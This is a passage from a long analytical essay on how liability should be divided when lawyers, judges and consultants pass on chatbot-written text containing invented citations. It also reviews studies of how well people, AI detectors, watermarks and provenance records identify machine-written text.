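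## The view that toolmakers and institutions should carry more of the burden

The company that runs the chatbot can also help the partner find out that a chatbot wrote the draft, by building a signal into its output. It can also work to make that output more accurate. People who hold the fourth view think courts have focused too narrowly on lawyers. They want more of the loss to fall on the companies that sell the tools, the employers whose staff use them, and the institutions that accept text without checking it. The partner could still be liable, because several parties can share one loss.

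### Who could prevent the error most cheaply

The law professor Guido Calabresi gave the economic version of this view in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. A loss should therefore usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent that kind of accident for the least money, because that party will then find prevention worthwhile. Whether that party behaved badly in the particular case matters much less.

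Suppose that one chatbot-drafted brief in fifty contains invented cases, and that each of those briefs costs the people involved $10,000. The expected loss is $200 per brief. If the partner can prevent it with $100 worth of time in a legal database, the partner should check. But if the toolmaker's software could look up every citation for a few cents before displaying the brief, and would catch as many errors, Calabresi's approach would put the loss on the toolmaker, even if the partner had been careless. The court might be able to prevent the loss even more cheaply, since it could run one program over every filing.

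The partner is a poor choice to carry the burden of hidden authorship on any plausible figures. To find out where a draft came from, the partner would have to question everyone who had worked on it, and might still get a false answer. The junior could disclose the use of the chatbot with almost no effort, and the toolmaker could mark the text automatically.

Calabresi also counted the cost of leaving a heavy loss on one person and the cost of running the legal system. A toolmaker with millions of customers can insure against a loss and spread it across them, an argument that Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court had made about manufacturers in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944). But pursuing the partner costs the legal system less, because a judge already has the partner's name and needs no expert evidence about software, whereas anyone suing a toolmaker has to prove which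 tool produced the error. In *Lacey*, Copeland had used three tools and could not say which one was responsible.

### The nearest person absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people misplace blame when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she wrote, the nearest human absorbs the blame, despite having had limited control over what the system did, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples included the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the plant's operators and the pilots.

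Sanctions over invented cases are similar in that the lawyer pays them, not the software company. *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025), in the National Law Review, describes a lawyer who used two commercial writing assistants and a cite-checking tool from the legal publisher Lexis. All nine cases in the brief had erroneous citations. Judge Amit Mehta ordered the lawyer to pay sanctions that included the other side's fees. He questioned but did not sanction a co-counsel who had not known about the AI or checked the citations.

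The partner is only partly comparable to Elish's operators, who had to make sense of confusing instruments in an emergency. The partner had no control over the chatbot but complete control over the filing, and could have looked up nine cases at any time before signing. Elish's idea fits the partner better if the complaint is that the brief contained a machine's undisclosed work, since the partner had no tool that would have revealed it. It fits the paralegal in *Ayinde* better still, because she appeared to be the author of a reply that others had written.

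### Employers and their staff

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. If the client loses because of the invented cases, the client can sue the firm for the junior's negligence without proving that the partner or anyone in management did anything wrong, so it doesn't matter that the partner didn't know about the chatbot. The rule moves the loss from individuals to an organisation that has insurance, although a partner who owns part of the firm still bears some of the loss.

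A court can add an employer's own share of fault to its employee's. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold, above which one defendant can be required to pay the other defendants' shares.

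Nguyen and colleagues set out an argument for treating an AI system as if it were an employee of the company that deploys it. The company could then no longer avoid liability by pointing to the system's autonomy, just as it cannot by pointing to an employee's. In the case of the brief, however, this argument may not make the toolmaker liable. The law firm put the chatbot to work, much as it might have hired a temporary researcher, so the firm looks like the employer. Holding the toolmaker liable requires treating the chatbot as a product. Software vendors may also count as agents of the employers who use them, as job applicants argue in *Mobley v. Workday*, but the employer usually remains liable alongside its agent.

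### What the partner could recover from the toolmaker

A partner who has paid a fine and the other side's costs might want the toolmaker to reimburse them, but contract law gives the partner little help. The junior opened the account and so made the contract, and its terms favour the company. Under OpenAI's terms of use from late 2024, the service was offered "as is", users were to check output before relying on it or sharing it, and compensation was capped at $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever was greater. Unlike a firm that licenses research software, a junior with a free chatbot account cannot negotiate better terms.

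Without a contract, the partner has to rely on tort law. The main obstacle is that American courts rarely award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss to a stranger. Product liability has a similar limit, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people trusted an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for California held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher was not liable to them. A partner fined $1,000 has a much weaker claim. Negligent misrepresentation does cover financial loss, but a partner who checked none of the cases would struggle to show justified reliance.

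Defamation law compensates people for harm from false statements themselves, so it has become the main test of whether toolmakers are liable for what their chatbots invent. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. Its answer included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl found that the claim was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company. She held that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. Robby Starbuck, an activist who sued Meta over false statements from its chatbot, settled that August before any ruling.

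The *Walters* ruling depended on warnings that Riehl had seen. An unwitting partner has seen none, because the warning appeared on the junior's screen and was not included with the text. This is probably the partner's best argument against a toolmaker, but it removes only one defence. The partner would still need a legal claim that allows recovery of a fine.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, found many other obstacles to holding AI companies liable in the United States. One is Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Whether it protects a chatbot depends on how the system works, such as whether it only quotes existing sources or composes new text. The three opposed blanket immunity for AI companies, warned against broad liability, and wanted the law to reward specific investments in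 making models more trustworthy.

The European Union has gone further, but not in a way that helps the partner. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract. The Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, so a chatbot released earlier falls under the old rules. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Under its preamble, purely financial loss is not covered and information is not a product. Only individuals can claim, so a law firm cannot. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault against AI companies under national law.

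### Duties to mark machine-written text

Laws that require toolmakers to mark AI output may help the partner more than a right to sue would, because the partner could then find out about the chatbot before signing. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Place | Start date | Plain text | What the partner would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market | Covered | Nothing, without a detection service |
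| California | August 2, 2026, after a postponement | Not covered, only images, video and audio | Nothing |
| China | September 1, 2025 | Covered | A notice in the text, unless someone took it out |

China's rules come closest to ensuring that the partner is told directly, because they require visible notices on text as well as hidden data in files. But a provider can supply a copy without the notice if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The rules also forbid people to remove labels maliciously, which puts the duty back on the originator.

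In Europe, Article 50 of the AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-written text in a form that software can read. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once.

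The European Commission (2026) explained what this means in guidelines. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* notes that they are not binding but should shape how national authorities enforce the Act. Providers need not mark corrections to grammar and spelling, minor polishing or translations. They must mark summaries and rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning of a text. The marking requirement clearly covers the junior's chatbot-written argument, but not one-word answers or computer code.

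Most large providers have chosen watermarks, which for text are statistical patterns in the choice of words. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* reports that users cannot see the mark in Claude's text or turn it off, and that roughly 190 companies have committed to the same framework. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models whose text carries a mark, though on six it may be unreliable if the user changes certain settings. Anthropic applies the marks worldwide, so the EU's rule also affects text written outside the EU, such as a brief written in Chicago.

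The partner still has no easy way to read the mark. According to the Commission, providers must make detection available to anyone who may be exposed to the text. As of early December 2026, Anthropic offers it only as a private preview, for organisations such as regulators, the police, news media, researchers and schools, and for some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Its examples of eligible organisations do not include law firms or courts. Until a common standard exists, the Commission allows companies to use their own detection tools, so a partner who suspected a chatbot but did not know which one would need access to several tools.

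A positive result would also be weaker evidence for the partner than it seems. Anthropic warns that a mark may appear because someone used Claude to proofread or summarise their own writing, and that heavy editing, paraphrasing or mixing with other text can remove it. Short texts may carry no mark at all. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters of the EU's code of practice settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words, because watermarking shorter passages can harm their quality. A junior who asks a chatbot only for a few supporting cases to paste into a draft may get a list shorter than that.

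Article 50 also requires some visible labels, but they would not reach the partner. They apply to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and the Commission treats private professional correspondence and a consultant's advice to a client as unpublished. An email from a junior to a partner would be unpublished too. A scientific paper is published, but it needs no label if people with relevant knowledge have reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Commission gives academic peer review as an example of such review, which must at least include checking the facts. It is doubtful that the reviewers who let "Certainly, here is" through in the papers Glynn collected had checked the facts.

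The Act also does not move responsibility from one person to another. The Commission explains that people who merely pass on AI content, without being providers or users of the system under the Act, keep whatever legal responsibility they already had. The partner's duty under Rule 11 is unchanged. The Act's requirements for toolmakers may even add to that duty, because once a partner can check a draft for marks in a few seconds, judges may start to treat not checking as careless.

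### How mock jurors divide the blame

If a dispute over AI text reached an American jury, the jurors would probably have to divide the fault in percentages. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people do this. They recruited 199 US participants online and trained them in the basic legal tests for negligence. Each participant judged two of four hypothetical incidents. In one, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. The others involved a fake kidnapping call using a cloned voice, a harmful diet plan and deleted business files.

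The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. Then the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last stage, participants learned legal rules for converting fault into payments and repeated the task with a calculator that showed how much each party would pay.

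Of the 190 participants whose answers on both accidents passed the attention check, 69 (36%) had put some fault on the AI system at least once. The researchers then tracked that fault in 97 sets of answers. In 71 of them (73%), some of it went to the user or the victim rather than the company, which the researchers call "blame leakage". Much of this may be only arithmetic. If the company had 40% of the fault, the user 35%, the victim 10% and the AI system 15%, removing the AI system and scaling up the other shares proportionally would give them about 47%, 41% and 12%. When the researchers allowed for this, the user or victim still took more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 sets (27%).

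The study's other question was about liability cliffs, its term for points where one more percentage point of fault changes the payment completely. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault. In most American states, the victim's compensation falls by $1,000. In the few that keep the old rule of contributory negligence, the victim gets nothing. Some states bar victims who are at least half at fault from recovering anything. Defendants face cliffs too, because under joint and several liability a company that is 1% at fault can have to pay the whole $99,000 if the person who was 98% at fault has no money.

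The researchers expected participants who learned about a cliff to adjust their findings to help the victim, but found only a small effect. Of the 258 sets of answers from participants who learned of one, 10 crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 from those who did not. None of the four cliff rules had a statistically significant effect alone. Together they raised the share of outcomes on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 7.6. Participants who crossed a cliff rarely mentioned the money. One cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and gave almost the same reasons as before.

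A partner who sued a toolmaker would be the victim in such a trial, and would be partly at fault for not checking the cases. In a contributory negligence state, that fault alone could end the claim. In a state with a fault threshold, the claim would fail if the partner's share reached it, and elsewhere the partner would recover less. The study suggests that some of the fault people first assign to the chatbot could end up with the partner. But its participants read short descriptions individually, without deliberating, and none of the accidents involved someone who passed on text without knowing a machine had written it. Jurors might be more lenient toward a person who did not know that an AI system was involved.

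*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why companies escape some blame. The 960 people it surveyed in the United States mostly knew that AI output can be false but were often unaware of problems in how companies design and release the systems. A juror who has heard of invented cases, but not of the grading methods that encourage models to guess, will more easily see what the partner should have done than what the toolmaker should have.

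Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single harm. A client who lost a case over an invented citation could then collect all the damages from a careless toolmaker, which would have to recover a share from the law firm. The researchers' data suggest that jurors would not invent fault to make a rich company pay, but an experiment cannot settle whether the rule would be fair to a toolmaker that was 1% at fault.

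### When institutions pass on machine text themselves

Courts and governments have also published machine-written errors, apparently without the person in charge knowing where they came from. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out mistakes in them. Neals's order, in a shareholder lawsuit, misquoted earlier decisions. Wingate's order, which blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools, named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law.

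That October Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges to ask whether they had used AI. According to the National Law Review, he believes judges should meet at least the same standard as the lawyers they penalise. Both judges replied later that month. Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone, against his chambers' policy. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in drafting. In each case staff had released the draft before the usual checks.

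In the terms used for the brief, the intern was the originator and Neals was an unwitting intermediary. He and Wingate both accepted responsibility and tightened their procedures. Neals put his ban on AI in writing, and Wingate arranged for a second reviewer and for printed copies of every cited case. Neither had to pay anything. Rule 11 binds people who present papers to a court, not the court itself, so the lawyers who found the mistakes could not bill anyone for their time. The judges explained the errors frankly, but Ridgeway had been frank too in *Withers*, and Aycock still fined her and removed her from the case. An error in a judgment can also have wider consequences, because other lawyers may cite it as law.

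Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps it penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in mid-2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to academic work that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which included the first disclosure that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

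So the contractor answered for its staff, as vicarious liability would suggest, by giving up part of its fee. The department was both the receiving institution and an intermediary, since it published the report under its own name. It was also more involved than the partner, because according to the corrected report it had licensed the AI tool and hosted it on its own cloud account. It could have required Deloitte to declare any use of the tool and supply a copy of every source. Nobody asked the model's developer to contribute. An outside academic spent his own time finding the errors, the outcome Calabresi's approach is meant to avoid.

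### What toolmakers can foresee

Toolmakers object that they cannot anticipate every use of a general chatbot. The same request for court decisions about airline injuries might come from a lawyer, a student or a novelist, and only the lawyer can know that a judge will read the answer. The company also cannot know that a junior lawyer will delete the chatbot's warning and send the text to a partner.

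This is a good objection to making toolmakers liable for concealed authorship. An accurate draft does no harm until someone misrepresents who wrote it, and the toolmaker plays no part in that. The objection is weaker when the tool invents legal cases. Negligence law usually requires a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, not each step leading to it, and developers have known since *Mata* in 2023 that lawyers file cases chatbots invent. Software can also easily recognise a legal citation by its form. The objection hardly applies to companies that sell AI research tools specifically to lawyers, because they sell those tools for lawyers to rely on.

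Broad liability would have drawbacks even where the harm is foreseeable. The cheapest precaution for a toolmaker may be to have its chatbot refuse legal questions. That would protect law firms, which can still use their databases, but people without a lawyer, such as Felicity Harber, would lose a source of help. Refusal also doesn't prevent every invented reference. In tests by Topaz and colleagues, the model that declined about half the requests still invented some of the references it gave.

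Judges reasonably worry that a lawyer who can blame the software will stop checking. If toolmakers reimbursed every fine, a partner would gain nothing by spending $100 on looking up cases, and the toolmaker's improvements would probably not make up for the lost checks. But this is a reason not to reimburse the partner. It does not apply to the client or the opposing party, who could not have prevented the error and had no duty to look for it. A court could let them recover their losses from the signer, the firm and a careless toolmaker together, while refusing to let the signer pass on a fine. The signer would have the same reason to check as before, and the toolmaker would gain a reason to add a citation lookup.

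## Can people tell that a text was written by a machine?

People who accept that the partner did not know about the chatbot may still say the partner should have known. That is an accusation of negligence, and it makes sense only if a reasonably careful person in the partner's position could have found out. If nobody could have, the partner was not careless about where the brief came from, though failing to check the cases is a separate question. If most lawyers would have recognised a chatbot's prose by the second page, the partner's ignorance is much harder to excuse, and a judge may suspect conscious avoidance.

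A judge also has to ask what the partner could have found out on the day of signing. The tools for recognising machine text are far better in December 2026 than they were in March 2023, when Peter LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief.

### Readers without software

In early experiments, readers did little better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises some of them. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people judging short self-descriptions were right 50% to 52% of the time. Training readers to recognise the output of GPT-3, a model from 2020, raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

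Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that people who often used chatbots for writing did much better. They paid nine native English speakers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four of the readers did not use chatbots for writing. They recognised 57% of the machine-written articles but also labelled about half of the human ones machine-written, so they were more or less guessing. The other five often used chatbots to edit or write. On the same articles, they recognised 93% of the machine-written ones and mislabelled only 3% or 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

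The four weaker readers still rated their certainty at about 4 out of 5. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine, and by that standard almost every legal brief would look machine-written. The frequent users looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

The group had only five people. The researchers found one excellent reader and then recruited four more with a similar background. One of the five identified only 17% of the articles by the newest model in the study. All the models dated from 2024, so the result may not hold for today's models.

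Most readers cannot reliably tell. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026. Of 24 results on text, only two were clearly better than chance, although many of the studies had so few readers that only a very high score could have counted as clear. On documents that people use to judge the writer, such as application statements, essays and manuscripts, readers were right 58% of the time. Twenty experienced surgeons were right 54% of the time on full-length papers in their own field. Some readers clearly can tell, however. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99%.

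One study in the review is directly relevant to people who unknowingly pass on AI-written material. Twenty-one women exchanged messages with either a person or a chatbot. Their accuracy in telling which was 85% when the researchers had warned them that they might be talking to a machine, and 52% when they had not. The sample was very small and a conversation differs from a brief, but the gap suggests that people are worse at recognizing machine-written text when they have not been warned, which supports those who blame concealment.

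*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news items from 1,054 people, who rated human and machine text almost identically. About 98% of the items were machine-written and the models were old, so the comparison with human writing is weak. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, a tiredness effect that may matter more in an office than the ratings do.

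People can also spot machine text because its users have not tried to hide it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters did well at picking out survey answers written by language models. The paper attributes this to survey takers not trying to evade detection, and calls human judgment a reasonable guide "if only for the moment".

An ordinary law firm partner who relied on reading alone could not be expected to notice that a machine wrote a text. A partner who edits chatbot drafts every day is more open to blame for missing it, because negligence law generally expects people to use whatever special knowledge they have.

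### How detectors work

Detectors look for statistical versions of the patterns that the frequent users noticed. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so running one over a finished text shows how predictable each word was. Perplexity summarises the result as a single number, which is 10 if every word had a probability of one in ten and 2 if every word had a probability of one half. Machine text tends to score low because models generate text by choosing likely words. GPTZero, a commercial detector, combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies through the text. Binoculars, a free tool, compares the probabilities that two different models give the same words.

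Other detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine writing to tell the two apart. Pangram, a commercial classifier, does not use perplexity. Its maker reports repeatedly retraining it on difficult human texts to reduce false alarms.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages that 99 writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. The three detectors caught nearly all of 297 passages that recent models had written from a simple request. They missed 10% to 18% of passages in which the models imitated a particular author, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

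Until recently a partner would have needed one of these specialised products to check a text. In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* drew widespread mockery for asking Claude whether AI had written a story it had published, which went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The prize's organisers cleared the author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, argue that chatbots became able to make this judgement only a few months later. They gave chatbots single documents, without web access or writing samples, and asked who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, where Pangram flagged none. One of the paper's co-authors works for Pangram's maker. In 2024 GPT-4o judged the prose correctly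 only 55% of the time, on a smaller sample.

The price of checking has also fallen. Desai and colleagues could check 1,000 documents of about 750 words for $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 at Pangram's standard price.

Drafts that combine human and machine work are harder to identify. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the best chatbots were right only 77% to 81% of the time. Some of those texts were lightly edited, with a median of 2% of the words changed. A detector may also be unable to judge the brief's references, the part that matters most. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that, according to Pangram's documentation, the detector is not meant for lists of references or AI translations.

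Even at three cents a test, it is unclear whether a careful partner would run a detector. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a well-known American negligence case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A lawyer therefore could not safely rely on the defense that nobody else at the firm uses a detector.

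Pasting a client's draft into an outside AI-detection service can breach confidentiality. If the service flags the draft, the partner can only ask the junior about it, which the partner could have done without the test. The test would be more clearly worth running where a court requires a certificate that no AI was used, because the partner is then vouching for the origin of the text.

### What a flag is worth

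How much to trust a detector's flag depends on how common machine-written text is among the documents being checked. Suppose a court receives 1,000 documents, 50 of them machine-written, and runs a detector that catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. The detector flags 45 of the machine-written documents and 9 or 10 of the 950 that people wrote, so about 83% of its flags are right.

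If only 10 of the 1,000 documents are machine-written, the same detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990. Only about 48% of its flags are right, so a judge who punished the author of every flagged document would punish an innocent person slightly more than half the time.

If *p* is the share of documents that are machine-written, *s* the share of those the detector catches, and *f* the share of human documents it wrongly flags, the chance that a flag is right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is small, this chance depends mainly on *f*. Researchers therefore often compare detectors by how much machine text they catch while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of human text, as *ARB* (2026) does.

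The best current detectors have false-alarm rates far below 1%. With the rates Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon, even the court with only 10 machine-written documents could expect about 99% of its flags to be right. But they measured false alarms on English texts they trusted to be human-written. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram had labelled human. Some of those articles may have been machine-written. If none were, and the same rate applied to the court's documents, only about two-thirds of its flags would be right.

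How an institution interprets the results also affects *f*. Some detectors return a "mixed" verdict for text they score as partly machine-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers counted both mixed and less confident verdicts as AI use.

### Writers whom detectors wrongly flag

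The best-known complaint about detectors is that they mistake the work of people writing in a second language for machine text. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that several popular detectors often did this. A likely reason is that these writers tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their prose more predictable. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that its own product showed a significant difference between native and second-language writers only on texts under 300 words.

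Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts by non-native English writers. The manuscripts came from the records of an editing company that employs one of the researchers, and each had an original version and one corrected by a native speaker. The table shows results for some of the documents from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treated as human-written.

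| Detector | Type | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Simple word statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Model probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Better English lowered the number of false alarms in some detectors and raised it in others. Park and colleagues did not include native writers or test the main commercial products, so their study cannot show whether those products still falsely flag non-native writers more often than native ones. It does show that a non-native writer's risk of a false alarm depends heavily on which detector an institution chooses.

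Free detectors seem especially likely to mistake human writing for machine writing. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, reports that open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, while the Pangram detector made almost no errors. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 older web pages in a control set, while an open detector flagged 1,593 of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Pangram claims one mistake per 24,000 documents, which is not far from its result in that study. But Pangram 4 caught only about 71% of machine-written text in languages other than English, so a clean result on a French or Korean document is weaker evidence that a person wrote it.

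The evidence about other groups is thinner. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI on schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

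A newer problem is that detectors flag writing by people who used AI only to improve their own prose. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. Neither detector flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. They then had a model rewrite each abstract to improve the prose, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the rewritten versions and GPTZero 38% to 49%. The detectors were right in the sense that a model had changed the words, but a journal that took the flag as proof that a machine had written the paper would be wrong about someone who did the research, wrote the abstract and wanted better English. Many non-native writers are in that position.

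The flags also varied by subject. Among originals from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Some authors had probably used AI, so some of these flags were probably correct. But scores were also higher for abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary. Karr and colleagues recommend treating a flag as weak evidence and looking at drafts and revision histories before accusing anyone.

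### Watermarks, attached records and copying

A detector has to infer a text's origin from its style, while a watermark is deliberately added to mark the text as machine-written. Google DeepMind described its text watermarking system, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024.

In a simplified version of the watermark, the model draws two candidate words at each step according to its usual probabilities. A secret key, combined with the last few words, gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, as if by a coin toss. The candidate with the higher number goes into the text, with ties broken at random. The real system runs many such rounds as a tournament. Averaged over all possible keys, each word is as likely as it would be without the watermark, so a reader notices nothing.

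Anyone with the key can recompute each word's number, which is 0 or 1. The numbers average 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text, because when the two candidates are different words, the winner has a 1 three times out of four. If the candidates differ 40% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6. Short passages are hard to judge because unmarked text would reach 0.6 by chance about one time in ten over 50 words, compared with about three times in a thousand over 200 words. A mark is also hard to add where only one next word makes sense, as in an exact quotation.

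The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for attaching a signed history to a file. The software that makes the file records what it did, computes a hash (a short code derived from the file's contents), and signs the record cryptographically. If anyone changes the file without updating the record, the hash no longer matches. Some image generators, including Adobe Firefly, already attach such records.

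When the junior copies the chatbot's answer into a new document, a watermark is copied too because it is in the choice of words, but ordinary copying does not carry over a record attached to the original file.

| Method | What it reads | After someone copies the text into a new document | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Patterns in the wording | Still works | Anyone |
| Watermark | A signal that the toolmaker put in the wording | Still there | Whoever the toolmaker allows |
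| C2PA record | Signed information attached to the file | Normally lost | Anyone with suitable software, while the record is attached |

Editing weakens both detectors and watermarks, and *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) notes that text people and models wrote together is even harder to identify. A missing watermark therefore does not show that a person wrote the text. Europe's marking law puts watermarks into more text, but as of December 2026 it does not give most partners a way to read them.

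People may not notice a signal even when it is visible. Ide, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Signals of Provenance*, interviewed 28 people, 13 of them blind or with low vision, about AI labels on images, video and audio. Participants often overlooked the labels that platforms had added and relied on titles and comments instead. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people mistook information about origin for evidence of truth. A partner could make the same mistake by trusting a brief because it had no AI label, or by distrusting an accurate brief because it had one.

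### AI that people do not recognise as AI

Others besides Michael Cohen have mistaken AI for ordinary search. Google now places AI-written summaries above many of its search results. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have*, beSpacific's excerpt from Ars Technica's review of sanctions cases, reports that one California lawyer said he had taken these summaries for ordinary results. 404 Media's collection of explanations includes one from a New York lawyer who acknowledged using "Westlaw supported by Google Co-Pilot", although Copilot is Microsoft's product.

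The summaries can also be wrong about AI rules. Above the Law (2026) reports that Google's summary described a nonexistent Pennsylvania rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in every court filing. The claim seems to have come from a software vendor's blog post. Readers could have caught the error by checking the ordinary search results further down the page.

Writing assistants cause similar confusion. Judge Mehta sanctioned the lawyer Glenn Ellis over nine faulty citations. Ellis suspected that Grammarly and ProWritingAid, which many people think of as spelling and grammar checkers, had inserted the errors. Some of the errors were quotation marks around what he had meant as paraphrases. Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* (2025) reports that Mehta called him reckless for not verifying the citations. Mehta's advice was to "check your legal citations for accuracy,"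 as lawyers learn to do in their first year.

Catherine Dorsey, the co-counsel, had signed that brief and filed it while Ellis was travelling. She told Mehta that she had reviewed it and had "no reason to know or suspect" that the citations were false. He in effect accepted that she could not have known about the AI, and he did not sanction her for the check she had skipped. Judge Aycock fined Ridgeway and McClinton in *Withers* for much the same omission.

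Judges have been less patient with people who drafted the text themselves or were responsible for the staff who did. In Oregon, Bill Ghiorso filed a brief with 15 fake citations and nine fake quotations, and blamed a paralegal. According to Gizmodo's *Attorney Hit With Historic Fine for Citing AI-Generated Cases*, he said his staff had asked Google whether the cases were real and received an AI answer that they were. The appeal judges accepted that Google would give that answer but held that he should have known the risk of filing unchecked citations. Their usual fines of $500 for each fake citation and $1,000 for each false quotation came to $16,500, which they capped at $10,000.

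Ghiorso's staff tried to check, which is more than most of the lawyers in these cases did. Their mistake was asking a language model about the kind of error that language models make. A paralegal who saw only a search page deserves some sympathy for this, but lawyers learn in law school where to look up a case.

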